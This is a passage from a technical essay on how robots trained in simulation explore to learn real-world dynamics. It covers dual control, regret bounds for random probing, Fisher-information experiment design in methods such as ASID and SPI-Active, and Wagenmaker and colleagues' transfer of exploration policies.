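where $\alpha$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later costs count for less, and primes mark the values one step later. A probing action raises the immediate cost but tends to shrink $P'$, which can lower the future cost. Nobody has to add a separate bonus for curiosity, because the equation already gives information exactly the value it has for control.

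It is hard to solve. Even for this tiny robot, $V$ depends on six numbers: the lean, two means and three entries of the covariance matrix. A grid with 100 values for each would have a trillion points. With ten unknown parameters, describing the uncertainty about them takes 65 numbers. The distribution is also rarely bell-shaped when the dynamics are nonlinear. According to *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Feldbaum was calling approximate methods the most important problem for the immediate future by 1963.

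That is still largely the situation. Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, proved that standard algorithms converge for a linear problem with no physical state, only uncertainty. Even then, they replaced the Gaussian noise with noise that takes a countable set of values, and they left open how closely the solutions match those of the original problem. Rantzer (2026), in *Minimax optimal dual control*, derived a rare explicit solution for linear systems with a single input. It guards against the worst disturbances and model parameters instead of averaging over them. Once the controller has collected enough data, it stops exploring and becomes certainty-equivalent.

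*Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) proves that even a perfect dual controller generally won't learn the truth eventually. In the paper's model, the outcome is a straight-line function of the action plus noise, and the decision maker has the right equation, updates its beliefs correctly and takes full account of the value of information. For example, if a seller choosing prices has the slope of the demand curve wrong, an error in the intercept can compensate, so that sales at the usual price are exactly as expected. Trying other prices costs money now, and as the seller becomes more certain, the expected benefit becomes too small to justify enough experiments to learn the slope. For any discount factor below one, apart from some exceptional cases, no strategy with a positive chance of learning the truth is optimal.

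This result supports forced exploration less than it might seem to. The ideal seller stops experimenting because it expects further experiments to cost more than they are worth. If its beliefs fairly summarize the evidence, a rule that forces it to continue would make it worse off on average. The argument for imposing such a rule on a robot is that its beliefs came from a simulator and often don't summarize the evidence fairly. A rule may also make sense when someone else benefits from the data, such as the owners of a thousand identical robots.

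### How large a random probe should be

Engineers can avoid solving Feldbaum's equation by using certainty-equivalent control and adding random pushes. *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (Simchowitz and Foster, 2020) works out how large the pushes should be for linear systems. (LQR, the linear quadratic regulator, is the problem of controlling a linear system at the lowest average quadratic cost, such as $x^2 + u^2$.) The paper measures an algorithm by its *regret*, which is its total cost minus that of the best fixed linear policy.

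Their algorithm works in periods that double in length. At the start of each period it refits the model, computes the best policy for the fitted model, and chooses a new size for the random pushes. With one state and one input, and ignoring constants, the trade-off in a period of $\tau$ steps looks like this. Pushes with variance $\sigma^2$ add a cost of $\tau\sigma^2$. They also leave a squared error in $b$ of about $1/(\tau\sigma^2)$. The cost per step rises with the squared error, so using the resulting model for a similar number of steps costs about $1/\sigma^2$. The total is

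$$\tau\sigma^2 + \frac{1}{\sigma^2},$$

which is smallest when $\sigma^2 = 1/\sqrt{\tau}$.

In units where the machine's own noise has a standard deviation of 1, the pushes should have a standard deviation of about 0.32 in a period of 100 steps, 0.1 in one of 10,000, and 0.03 in one of a million. If the pushes never shrank, the total performance lost to them would grow in proportion to time. If their variance shrank as fast as $1/\tau$, longer periods would not improve the estimate of $b$, and the total performance lost to using a wrong model would grow in proportion to time.

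With the right schedule, the regret after $T$ steps grows only as $\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. After a million steps, that is on the order of 1,000 units, or a thousandth of a unit per step. Simchowitz and Foster also proved that no algorithm can do fundamentally better. For almost any linear system, there is a similar one on which the regret must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{T}$. This counts against elaborate experiments in such systems, since a clever probe can reduce the constants but not the growth rate.

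Sometimes a robot needs no deliberate probing. If the engineers have already measured $b$, the balancing robot can learn $a$ from its normal motion. Tsiamis and colleagues list a result for this case in which regret grows only as the logarithm of $T$. *Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification* (2024) extends the idea to systems with a few unknown parameters. The algorithm needs no added pushes if bumps and other disturbances already move the machine enough to reveal those parameters.

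These results rest on assumptions that a simulation-trained robot may not meet. *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (2025) notes that the initial policy usually has to keep the real machine stable already, or the initial model has to be very accurate. The top-heavy robot with a gain of 0.4 fails the stability condition. The dynamics also have to stay fixed, because pushes that have shrunk almost to zero won't quickly reveal a worn motor. Low regret doesn't rule out a rare, expensive fall. Small random pushes work well in linear systems because their effects show up right away, but some tasks yield information only after a long sequence of correct actions.

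### Policies that learn from their own motion

The best practical objection to deliberate exploration comes from robots that already adapt without it. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) introduced rapid motor adaptation on the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot. They argue that a robot on unfamiliar ground has no time for experiments, because even three to five minutes of walking to collect data could cause repeated falls and serious damage.

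The system learned in two stages, both in simulation. In the first, the policy received the robot's state, its last action and eight numbers summarizing the true conditions. A network computed those eight from 17 numbers, including friction, payload and the strength of each motor. In the second stage, another network learned to estimate the eight numbers from the last half second of states and actions. It can do this because the same command moves a leg differently on ice than on concrete, or with a heavy load than without one. On the real robot, this network updates its estimate ten times a second, and the policy uses the latest one.

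In simulated tests with changing conditions, the robot succeeded in 73.5% of episodes, compared with 76.2% for a policy that received the true conditions and 62.4% for one trained only with domain randomization. On hardware, the robot crossed an oily plastic sheet with plastic-wrapped feet in 90% of runs. It also carried up to 12 kilograms, twice the heaviest load in its training. Without the adaptation network, it mostly stayed upright under loads above 8 kilograms but couldn't move forward.

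Later systems extend the idea to a wide range of machines. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained a separate expert for each of 1,000 simulated quadrotors (drones with four propellers), then trained one small network with memory to imitate all of them. That network flew ten real quadrotors weighing 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms and adapted to each within milliseconds. *LocoFormer* (2025) reports a single policy with a long memory that controls a variety of real legged and wheeled robots.

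Giving the policy memory can even make the two balancing robots distinguishable. Suppose the policy pushes against 0.8 times the current lean plus 0.2 times the previous one. The push is no longer a fixed multiple of the current lean, so the recordings now determine both $a$ and $b$ without a probe. Reacting to an old lean makes the correction less exact, so the variance of the lean is higher than with the plain gain of 1, by about 8% on the steady robot and 18% on the top-heavy one. This is a smaller increase than the probe caused. But after 100 steps the standard error of $b$ is still about 0.5, so the robot needs roughly 25 times as many steps to estimate $b$ as precisely as it would with the probe.

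Kumar and colleagues also argue that a robot doesn't need to separate conditions that have identical effects. In their simulated tests, a version that estimated the physical parameters succeeded in only 56.5% of episodes, well below the version that estimated the eight-number summary. This is a good argument when the indistinguishable machines need the same action, but the two balancing robots have different best gains, 0.78 and 1.09.

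### When normal movement is informative enough

Ordinary walking and flying reveal the dynamics that the robot needs to know at that moment. Each step loads the legs and tests the ground, and a quadrotor's thrust-to-weight ratio affects its whole flight because it constantly works against gravity. Gentle driving, by contrast, doesn't depend on the limit of the tyres' grip, which starts to matter when the driver has to brake hard. Better memory won't help if nothing in the past half second, or the past month, depended on that limit. *Autonomous Emergency Braking With Driver-In-The-Loop* (2024) describes a system that deliberately excites the tyres to estimate the maximum friction, while still following the driver's input.

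Training also limits these adaptive policies. Kumar and colleagues gave their policy the true conditions while it learned to walk, and each of the RAPTOR experts flew only one quadrotor. Neither training process rewarded an action for what it revealed. Reinforcement learning that included the memory from the start could produce a policy that probes, if small test movements early on raised the total reward in simulation. That would be an approximate form of dual control, but the policy would learn to look only for differences that the simulator contains. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) similarly criticizes these policies for learning correlations between recent motion and simulator settings without learning to predict what an action will do. Its method instead adapts the policy to real dynamics that may lie outside the training range.

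A robot can learn some objects' dynamics only by attempting the task. In *Scouting the Dynamics Gap*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested a robot that must slide a brick with unknown friction or lift a bar with an unknown centre of mass. After each attempt, their method, SCOUT, compares the predicted outcome with the actual one and revises a shared summary of the object's dynamics, which changes the next action. In simulation, an earlier method needed about five attempts on average to slide the brick correctly, and SCOUT needed fewer. Every attempt aims at the target, so this counts as ordinary operation, and it works because a miss is informative and does almost no harm. But if the target is close to the edge of the table, the first informative attempt may send the brick onto the floor.

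## Designing experiments that reveal the most

A robot can choose how hard to push and in which direction, and its engineers can estimate beforehand how much they will learn from each push. The calculation is easiest when the simulator's only errors are in its parameters. Suppose the table is flat and its friction is the only unknown.

### What one shove reveals

The puck slides a distance $d = v^2/(2\mu g)$. Suppose the arm knows the speed $v$ exactly and a camera measures the distance with a standard error of 1 centimetre. The precision of the friction estimate then depends on how much the distance changes when the friction changes:

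$$\frac{\partial d}{\partial \mu} = -\frac{v^2}{2\mu^2 g}.$$

If $\mu$ is 0.2 and the arm pushes the puck at 1 metre per second, the puck slides about 25 centimetres. Each 0.01 increase in $\mu$ shortens the slide by about 1.3 centimetres, so the camera's 1-centimetre error causes an error of about 0.008 in $\mu$. At 0.5 metres per second, the puck slides only 6 centimetres, and the same camera error causes an error of about 0.031 in $\mu$.

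With one unknown and a normally distributed measurement error of standard deviation $\sigma$, the Fisher information from one push is

$$I(\mu) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\left(\frac{\partial d}{\partial \mu}\right)^2 = \frac{v^4}{4\mu^4 g^2 \sigma^2}.$$

The faster push has a Fisher information $I$ of about 16,000 and the slower one about 1,000. By the *Cramér–Rao bound*, any unbiased estimate (one that is right on average) has a variance of at least $1/I$, or $1/(nI)$ after $n$ independent repetitions. The square root of 1/16,000 is about 0.008, the error given above.

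Doubling the speed of a push gives 16 times the information but also 4 times the kinetic energy, which can make the push more dangerous. The robot would need 16 slower pushes to get as much information as one faster push, and together they would put four times as much energy into the puck. The faster push is therefore better if the main concern is time or total wear. If the main danger is the puck sliding off the table, slower pushes are better, because with a friction coefficient of 0.1 the faster push sends the puck 51 centimetres and a slower one only 13.

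Extra speed also stops helping at some point. If the arm's speed is uncertain by 1%, that alone causes a 2% error in $\mu$, or 0.004, however hard it pushes. At 2 metres per second the camera contributes an error of only 0.002, so pushing harder would add danger but barely improve the estimate.

### Several unknowns at once

Real robots have many unknowns, which makes the information a matrix. Let $\theta$ be the list of unknown parameters and $p_\theta(\tau)$ the probability of recording the episode $\tau$ if their values are $\theta$. Then

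$$\mathcal{I}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)^\top\right].$$

The matrix measures how sharply the probability of a recording changes when the parameters change. If nearby parameter values make the recording about equally likely, the recording can't tell them apart. The Cramér–Rao bound becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\theta - \theta\rVert^2 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{T}\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\mathcal{I}(\theta)^{-1}\right),$$

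where $\hat\theta$ is any unbiased estimate from $T$ independent episodes. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Here those entries are the smallest variances that the separate estimates can have, so the bound limits the total squared error. With enough data, the maximum-likelihood estimate comes as close to the bound as one likes. An experiment that lowers the bound therefore lowers the error that the robot can actually achieve.

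This is why engineers minimize the trace of the inverse, which statisticians call *A-optimal design*. Maximizing the trace of the information matrix itself can favor a much worse experiment. Suppose one experiment gives information of 100 about friction and 0.01 about mass, and another gives 10 about each, with zero off-diagonal terms in both matrices. The first has the larger total, 100.01 against 20, but its total squared error can't go below about 100, whereas the second can reach 0.2. For the balancing robot with a fixed gain and no probe, the matrix has no inverse and the bound is infinite, so A-optimal design rules out that experiment.

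Squared errors in friction and mass shouldn't be added directly because they have different units. Measuring the mass in grams instead of kilograms could change which experiment comes out best. Engineers therefore have to scale the parameters first, for example by dividing each by the range of values they consider plausible.

How much an experiment reveals depends on the unknown values it is meant to measure. The push at 1 metre per second measures friction to within 0.002 if the true value is 0.1, but only to within 0.031 if it is 0.4. Engineers therefore can't pick the best experiment for a table without already knowing its friction. In practice, they either average the information over many plausible values or start from a rough estimate.

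### One episode on the real arm

Memmel and colleagues built ASID around the idea that almost any contact reveals a ball's mass. The method has five steps and averages over plausible values.

1. Train an exploration policy in simulation. Each episode uses parameters drawn at random from a chosen range, and the policy earns more reward the smaller it makes $\operatorname{tr}(\mathcal{I}^{-1})$.
2. Run that policy on the real robot for one episode and record what happens.
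3. Replay the recorded actions in the simulator under many parameter settings, and search for the settings whose motion best matches the recording.
4. Train a new policy for the actual task in the corrected simulator.
5. Run the task policy on the real robot with no further training.

For the first step, Memmel and colleagues assume that the next state is the simulator's prediction $f_\theta(s_h, a_h)$ plus normally distributed noise. The information is then

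$$\mathcal{I}(\theta, \pi) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h} \nabla_\theta f_\theta(s_h,a_h)\,\nabla_\theta f_\theta(s_h,a_h)^\top\right].$$

The program can estimate the gradients by changing each parameter slightly and measuring how far the predicted next state moves. The policy therefore learns to reach situations where the next state depends strongly on the unknown parameters.

In one simulated test, a ball lay on a surface with three patches of different friction, and ASID's policy learned to strike it into all three. In another, only one of four balls had unknown friction. ASID targeted that ball, while an exploration method based on disagreement among learned models kept disturbing the other three because their movements were novel.

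Memmel and colleagues ran two tests on a real Franka Panda arm. In the first, the arm had to pick up a rod whose weight distribution was unknown and balance it on a perch. ASID succeeded in 6 of 9 attempts, while a policy trained with domain randomization succeeded in none. In the second, the arm had to shoot a puck into a target zone on a waxed board, where each shot moved the wax and slightly changed the friction. ASID landed 7 of 10 shots, while domain randomization landed 3 of 10.

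The samples are small, and the rod result is more convincing than the shuffleboard result. If the methods were equally good, all six rod successes would fall to ASID by chance only about 0.5% of the time, while a split as lopsided as the one observed on the shuffleboard would happen about 9% of the time. The rod test is also hard for the baseline, which has to choose a grip without having touched the rod, so no amount of training can tell it where the weight is. The rod result is therefore good evidence that the robot needed a measurement, but it doesn't show that the measurement had to be optimized.

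In simulated tests, the rod tilted by an average of 12, 4 or 15 degrees after random exploration, depending on whether its weight was on the left, in the middle or on the right. After ASID's exploration, it tilted by less than 1 degree in every case. When the simulated task was to strike a ball to a target, ASID more than doubled the success rate, from about 11% with random exploration to 28%, but the robot still missed most of the time.

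On the real rod, ASID succeeded in 2 of 3 attempts with the weight on the left, 3 of 3 with it on the right, and 1 of 3 when the centre of mass was near the middle. Memmel and colleagues attribute the failures in the middle to ambiguity, because the fit had to recover both the rod's inertia and the friction beneath it, and the recording didn't separate the possibilities well enough. With three attempts per position, the pattern could be luck, but the same ambiguity appears in larger robots with far more parameters.

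### Experiments on a robot that can fall

Exploration is riskier for a walking robot, which may fall and break if it moves badly, than for an arm pushing a rod, which can usually try again. *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (Sobanbabu, He and colleagues, 2025) adapts the approach to legged robots. Its method, SPI-Active, keeps an already trained walking controller and optimizes only the commands it receives, because training an exploration policy from scratch to maximize information can produce erratic motion.

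The first stage roughly estimates the simulator's parameters. The robot performs hand-designed movements and ordinary walking while sensors record it. A program cuts the recording into short clips, starts the simulator from the robot's state at the beginning of each clip, and feeds in the recorded control inputs. It then searches for the parameters that make the simulated motion match the recorded motion. The parameters include the body's mass, centre of mass and inertia, along with settings for how the motors weaken near their limits.

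The second stage uses that estimate to design an experiment. A search program looks for the sequence of commands that minimizes $\operatorname{tr}(\mathcal{I}^{-1})$ in a simulator with the first-stage parameters. It can vary the robot's speed, turning rate, roll and pitch, and switch between four gaits. It penalizes commands that make the simulated robot fall. The real robot then carries out the chosen sequence, and the program refits the parameters.

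Sobanbabu and colleagues tested both stages on the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, carrying a 4.7-kilogram payload, about a third of the robot's weight. For each set of parameters, they trained new policies in simulation and ran them on the robot without position feedback. They trained the comparison policies on the standard model of the robot with the payload added, using either moderate or heavy domain randomization. The table gives the error on each task as a fraction of the error with the standard model and moderate randomization.

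| Task | Heavy randomization | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump forward 85 cm | 1.75 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Jump and turn 135° | 1.40 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Follow velocity commands | 1.06 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Follow roll and pitch commands | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.73 |

The paper's headline figure, a 42–63% improvement over the baselines, matches the first three rows. On roll and pitch, the improvement was 27% over moderate randomization and only 14% over heavy randomization.

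The second stage removed between 20% and 42% of the error that the first had left. Some of that improvement might come simply from having more data, so Sobanbabu and colleagues also ran the second stage with random commands. On the forward jump, the optimized commands gave a smaller distance error, 3.6 centimetres. The team reports this comparison for only one of the four tasks, so it is less clear how much the design of the commands contributed to the improvement in the other three tasks.

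The optimized commands made the robot move faster and use more forceful gaits, such as pronking, in which all four feet leave the ground together. The puck calculation predicts something like this, since energetic motion tends to be informative. The risk of such motion partly explains why the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, went through only the first stage. Its walking error fell by 13%. Sobanbabu and colleagues say the second stage is difficult to run on the humanoid because it has many moving parts and the safety risk is greater.

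### Good predictions from wrong parameters

SPI-Active got some of the Go2's parameters wrong. With 4.7 kilograms strapped to the robot, the estimated mass rose by only 2.44 kilograms. The estimated inertia about the roll axis grew almost sixteenfold, more than Sobanbabu and colleagues think the payload can explain. The fitting program penalizes departures from the standard values, which may explain part of the missing mass but not the excess inertia. The researchers suspect that the robot didn't roll and pitch enough to separate the parameters, so an error in one compensated for an error in another. The policies trained with these values still worked better than the baselines.

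In *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification*, Shin, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026) base an objection to the trace criterion on this. They consider a force pushing a damped mass. Faster, more abrupt motion carries more information about both the mass and the damping, but their effects on the motion can stay nearly the same. A heavier mass with less damping then follows almost the same path. In simulation, they fitted the two parameters first to a recording that kept their effects entangled, and then to one that separated them. Both fits matched their own recordings almost perfectly, but the fit to the entangled recording gave the wrong parameters and predicted a new recording much less accurately. A close match is therefore weak evidence that the parameters are right, just as the balancing robot's accurate predictions were weak evidence about its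 motor.

The trace criterion does take entanglement into account. If $S_i$ is the information about parameter $i$ that remains after allowing for errors in all the others, then

$$\operatorname{tr}(\mathcal{I}^{-1}) = \sum_i \frac{1}{S_i}.$$

Suppose an energetic experiment gives information of 1,000 about both mass and damping, but their effects have a correlation of 0.99. Then $S_i = 1{,}000 \times (1 - 0.99^2)$, or about 20. A gentler experiment that gives information of 10 about each, with no correlation, has $S_i = 10$. The criterion ranks the energetic experiment higher, which is correct if the simulator's equations and noise are exactly right. But that experiment relies on the 2% of its information that isn't shared between the parameters, and a small flaw in the simulator, or a search that stops slightly early, could easily corrupt it. Whether to choose the energetic experiment therefore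 depends on how much engineers should trust the assumptions behind the formula.

Shin and colleagues' alternative, IDTD, gives less credit for the amount of information an experiment yields and more for separating the parameters' effects. It divides a ten-second experiment into five segments and scores each parameter by the segment in which its effect is most distinct. It then adds the logarithms of the scores, so a single neglected parameter drags down the total. In simulations of a Go2 with 50 unknowns, the average error was 7.3% of a parameter's search range with IDTD, 10.3% with SPI-Active's criterion and 11.2% with a routine that moved the robot in each direction for a fixed time. In simulations of a small quadrotor, that routine did about as well as SPI-Active's criterion, and a third criterion beat both SPI-Active's and IDTD.

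They also trained new walking policies for the simulated Go2 with each set of parameters. The robot fell in 22% of trials without any identification, 2.6% with data from the simple routine, 1.8% with SPI-Active's criterion and 0.7% with IDTD. Fitting the simulator to data from even the simple routine brought most of the benefit, and better-designed experiments added much less.

The results on a real robot, a Booster K1 humanoid, favour designed experiments even less. The simulator's prediction error fell by 11.9% with the simple, undesigned routine, 10.0% with the experiment designed using SPI-Active's criterion and 14.4% with the one designed using IDTD. The test didn't suit SPI-Active's strengths, because without motion capture Shin and colleagues could estimate only motor and joint parameters, not the body's mass and inertia. They also report that better predictions did little to improve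 control of the real robot.

Premise 3 is right about what some experiments can reveal, but it doesn't imply that engineers always need to optimize them. A varied routine may already move every joint enough. Sometimes recordings of a faulty robot at work provide the data. In *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation*, Yu and Liu (2026) used only recordings of a wheeled robot doing its task with a broken axle to recalibrate its simulator. After the recalibration, the robot completed 70% of its runs on rough ground, compared with 26% when they only fine-tuned the policy on the recordings.

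### Learning only what the task needs

A robot may not need accurate values for all its parameters. For example, the puck may only have to stop within 5 centimetres of a target 50 centimetres away. The typical miss is $50 \times \delta/\mu$ centimetres, where $\delta$ is the error in the estimated friction. On a table with friction $\mu = 0.2$, this is 2 centimetres after one push at 1 metre per second, nearly 8 after one push at 0.5 metres per second, and 4.5 after three pushes at the slower speed. If a typical miss of 4.5 centimetres is acceptable, the robot can use the three slower pushes and avoid the risk of the faster one.

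Liang, Saxena and Kroemer (2020), in *Learning Active Task-Oriented Exploration Policies for Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap*, trained exploration policies on this principle. Let $J(\pi(\hat\theta), \theta)$ be the cost of doing the task on a machine with true parameters $\theta$, using the policy that is best for the estimate $\hat\theta$. The exploration policy minimizes the expected value of

$$\Psi = J(\pi(\hat\theta),\theta) - J(\pi(\theta),\theta),$$

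which is the extra cost of acting on the estimate instead of the truth. (A further term penalizes exploration that is itself too costly.) An error in a parameter that doesn't affect the task adds nothing to $\Psi$, so the policy has no reason to reduce it.

Their simplest test used two identical cups with unknown amounts of water, and the robot had to pour a set amount from one of them. It could weigh a cup by lifting it, but each reading was noisy. It lifted each cup once and then had four more lifts to divide between them. A policy trained to estimate both weights accurately used about 60% of those lifts on the cup it would pour from, while a policy trained to pour accurately used about 90%. Over ten real pours each, the first policy was off by an average of 22 grams and the second by 14 grams.

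The extra lifts can't easily explain a difference that large. The first policy weighed the useful cup 3.4 times on average, and the second 4.6 times. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings, so the second policy's error should have been about 14% smaller, but it was 36% smaller. With only ten pours each, luck probably accounts for some of the gap.

A second, larger test used 48 trials per method. The robot pressed down on a box and dragged it to a new position and angle, without knowing its mass or two of the friction values. The task-oriented policy learned to grip the box further from its centre of mass, which made the box's motion more sensitive to the friction that resists turning on the table. Exploring this way led to smaller and more consistent errors than using the policy trained to estimate all the parameters, which did no better than random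 exploration. Liang and colleagues explain that random drags were already fairly informative, so only knowledge of the task could improve on them.

*Learning What Matters* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also narrows down the parameters, but its method, QOED, selects those that the data can reveal most clearly and discounts information that could equally be about the others. For a simulated humanoid with 119 parameters, QOED concentrated on 16, which accounted for about half of the error in predicting the robot's motion. In another test, a real robot arm had to learn the properties of three cubes and then balance a stack of them. It succeeded in 89% of trials with QOED, compared with 17% with a version that did not discount the ambiguous information and 8% with one designed to gather information about all the parameters.

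Those two comparisons don't show that QOED beats ASID or SPI-Active. Both weaker versions maximize the trace of the information matrix, which can reward learning one parameter extremely well and another hardly at all, while ASID and SPI-Active minimize the trace of the inverse. The samples are also small, with six trials for each of three cube arrangements. In Shin and colleagues' simulated Go2, where the goal was to estimate all 50 parameters, QOED had an average error of 37%, the worst of the five methods. A high error is expected from a method that deliberately neglects some parameters, but policies trained with QOED's estimates weren't stable there either.

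Other recent systems use a language model to decide what to measure. *Real2Sim via Active Perception with Behavior Trees Automatically Generated by VLMs* (2026) describes a robot that uses a written request and a camera image to work out which physical properties the task requires, and measures only those. In *PhysCaP* (2026), one program proposes objects to touch and another ranks them by appearance, so a robot looking for a ripe avocado squeezes the black ones before the green ones. These systems reduce needless contact, but they choose measurements using the model's general knowledge instead of calculating how much each one would reveal.

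Exploring only what matters for one task leaves a robot less prepared for others. A robot that has weighed only the cup it pours from has little information about the other cup, and a friction estimate that predicts sliding distance to within 8 centimetres is too imprecise for a 2-centimetre target. Liang and colleagues reduce this problem by training over a range of goals, but only goals within that range influence what the robot learns. Like ASID and SPI-Active, their method also requires a simulator setting that matches the real machine well enough for the task.

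## Exploring when the simulator is structurally wrong

Experiments can't find the right simulator settings if none match the real machine. ASID and SPI-Active both finish by training a policy in the corrected simulator, so any error that the correction can't remove ends up in the policy. Training on hardware from scratch avoids this problem but usually takes too many episodes.

Wagenmaker and colleagues use a structurally wrong simulator to train a robot to explore. The robot then explores in the real world and learns the task from the data it collects there, without trying to correct the simulator. This can work because, as with ASID's ball of unknown mass, making useful contact takes less precision than doing the task. A simulator too inaccurate for learning to push a puck to an exact spot may still be accurate enough for learning to bump the puck around.

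### A lock that random actions can't open

Their proof uses a *combination lock*, a standard type of problem in which one wrong action spoils the whole sequence. At each of the $H$ steps in an episode, the robot can stay or leave. If it leaves early, it collects a little over half a point and can earn nothing more. If it is still there at step $H-1$, it chooses between the same two actions once more, this time for a chance at a full point. In the simulator, both actions win with probability $1/2$. On the real machine, one wins with probability $1/2+\varepsilon$ and the other with probability $1/2-\varepsilon$, and nobody knows which is which.

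Suppose $H = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Leaving at the first step is worth about 0.55. In the simulator, staying to the end is worth only 0.5 on average, so the best policy leaves at once. On the real machine, staying and then picking the better action is worth 0.6. The simulator is wrong only at the nineteenth step, which its best policy never reaches.

Adding random actions hardly helps. To reach step 19, the robot has to stay 18 times in a row. If it flips a coin at every step, it gets there in one episode in 262,144. If it follows the simulator's policy but replaces a fifth of its actions with coin flips, it stays with probability 0.1 at each step and gets there in one episode in $10^{18}$.

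Wagenmaker and colleagues used this example to prove two lower bounds. A robot without a simulator, which follows its current best estimate and sometimes acts at random, needs at least on the order of $2^{H/2}$ episodes. A robot that uses the simulator's task policy with random actions mixed in needs at least on the order of $2^H$. With fewer episodes, each robot's final policy falls measurably short of the best one on at least one of the two possible real machines. The first bound is probably loose. For $H = 20$, $2^{H/2}$ is only about 1,000, but a robot whose early data make leaving look better will typically need on the order of $2^H$ episodes to reach step 19 for the first time.

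An engineer could fix this simulator by changing one probability, so the error in the lock isn't strictly structural. But neither the lower bounds nor the algorithm that avoids them depends on whether such a fix exists.

### Transferring exploration instead of the task

The algorithm has four steps.

1. In the simulator, train a set of exploration policies for each step $h$ of the episode. Together they must reach every kind of situation that the simulator can produce at that step.
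2. On the real machine, pick one of these policies at random, follow it up to its step $h$, and then act at random until the episode ends. Repeat this for half of the available episodes.
3. Use the real data to estimate the value of each action, working backwards from the last step, and derive a task policy from the estimates.
4. Spend the remaining episodes comparing this policy with the one trained for the task in simulation, and keep whichever earns more.

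In the lock, the simulator correctly models how to reach step 19, so a policy that learned in simulation to stay 18 times can also reach that step on the real machine. Trying one final action there about a hundred times is then enough to tell, with few mistakes, whether its chance of winning is 60% or 40%.

The random actions in the second step are necessary because the exploration policies cover only the differences that exist in the simulator. Wagenmaker and colleagues show this with a two-step problem with four actions. In the simulator, the last three actions have identical effects, so a policy can cover everything by trying only the first and the fourth. On the real machine, either the second or the third is slightly better than the rest. The exploration policy never tries either one, so no number of episodes would reveal which is better.

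Random actions fix this without too many trials if the exploration policy first brings the robot close to the states it needs to reach. The number of trials required grows exponentially with the number of random steps needed. Wagenmaker and colleagues proved that, with an accurate enough simulator, the exploration policies bring the robot within a logarithmic number of steps of the relevant real states. The number of trials therefore grows only polynomially and stays manageable for long episodes.

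### What the guarantee requires

The theorem covers *low-rank* problems, in which a list of $d$ numbers computed from the state and action, $\phi(s,a)$, determines the probabilities of all the next states:

$$p(s' \mid s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a), \mu(s') \rangle.$$

Both the simulator and the real machine must have this form, though their lists can differ, and the robot needs to know only the simulator's. Let $A$ be the number of available actions, and let $\lambda$ measure how well simulated policies can cover the hardest direction in the space of these lists. The simulated and real next-state distributions may differ in total variation by at most

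$$\varepsilon \le \frac{\lambda}{64\,d\,H A^3}.$$

The algorithm then finds a policy within $\rho$ of the best after a number of real episodes on the order of

$$\frac{d^2 H^{16}}{\rho^8},$$

times a logarithmic term that grows with the number of value functions the learner considers. The required simulator accuracy doesn't depend on $\rho$. A fixed, imperfect simulator is therefore enough to get as close to the best policy as anyone likes, given enough real episodes.

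The exponent of 16 makes the bound useless for predicting how many episodes a robot will need. Even ignoring the other factors, $H^{16}$ falls below $2^H$ only when episodes are longer than about 108 steps. At 20 steps, $H^{16}$ is about $7 \times 10^{20}$, far more than the quarter of a million episodes needed to reach the end of the lock by coin flips. The theorem does establish how the number of episodes scales with episode length, and this scaling differs from that in the lower bounds.

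The accuracy condition is also very strict. By the simulation lemma, the transferred task policy loses at most $2H^2\varepsilon$. Since $\lambda$ can't exceed $1/d$ with the theorem's scaling, the condition limits this loss to

$$\frac{H}{32\,d^2A^3}.$$

With at least two actions and two features, that is less than 0.1% of $H$, the highest return the theorem allows for. In this setting, direct transfer already works almost perfectly by that measure, and the theorem is about removing the small remaining loss. The loss could still matter in a task whose only reward is a single point at the end of a very long episode. For the 20-step lock, the condition requires $\varepsilon$ to be below about 1/164,000, which excludes the example with $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

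Exploration transfer can succeed far outside this range. When Wagenmaker and colleagues ran a version of the lock with a simulator error of 0.5, the exploration policies soon led to the best policy, while the other methods failed throughout the test. They leave open whether the accuracy condition is necessary.

### From the lock to a real puck

For robots, Wagenmaker and colleagues replaced the theorem's exploration policies with ones that are easier to train. They trained a group of policies together with a network that predicts from the current state which policy is acting. Each policy receives the task reward plus a bonus when the network predicts correctly, so the policies learn to behave differently. Soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, then learns the task from the data these policies collect on the real robot.

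They first tested this on two simulated robots, where an altered copy of each simulator stood in for the real world. In one test, a robot arm had to touch a small hanging ball with the tip of a chopstick. The altered copy doubled the control frequency and changed the limits on the arm's movements. The transferred task policy never touched the ball, so its data contained no rewards to learn from and never led to success. The exploration policies touched the ball occasionally, which was enough for the arm to learn the task.

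The researchers also had to select some policies by hand for this test. They saved exploration policies throughout training, tried them in the altered simulator, and kept the few that found the ball. Policies trained only to be different did considerably worse than those also trained on task reward.

In the second test, a simulated Franka arm had to hammer in a nail whose position and stiffness were far outside the training range. Fine-tuning the transferred task policy on its own data partly worked, but using data from ten exploration policies was faster and led to a much higher success rate. Both tests changed settings that a simulator can represent, so they are evidence more about large parameter errors than about structural ones.

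The third experiment used a real Franka arm, which had to push a 75-millimetre puck from the middle of a surface to the edge. Policies trained in simulation failed on the real arm, even after training with randomized friction. Wagenmaker and colleagues then trained 15 exploration policies in simulation and spent about 90 minutes learning on the hardware. The arm learned the task in 6 of 6 runs. When they instead fine-tuned the transferred task policy, it succeeded in 0 of 6. If the two methods were equally good, all six successes would come from the exploration method only about 0.1% of the time.

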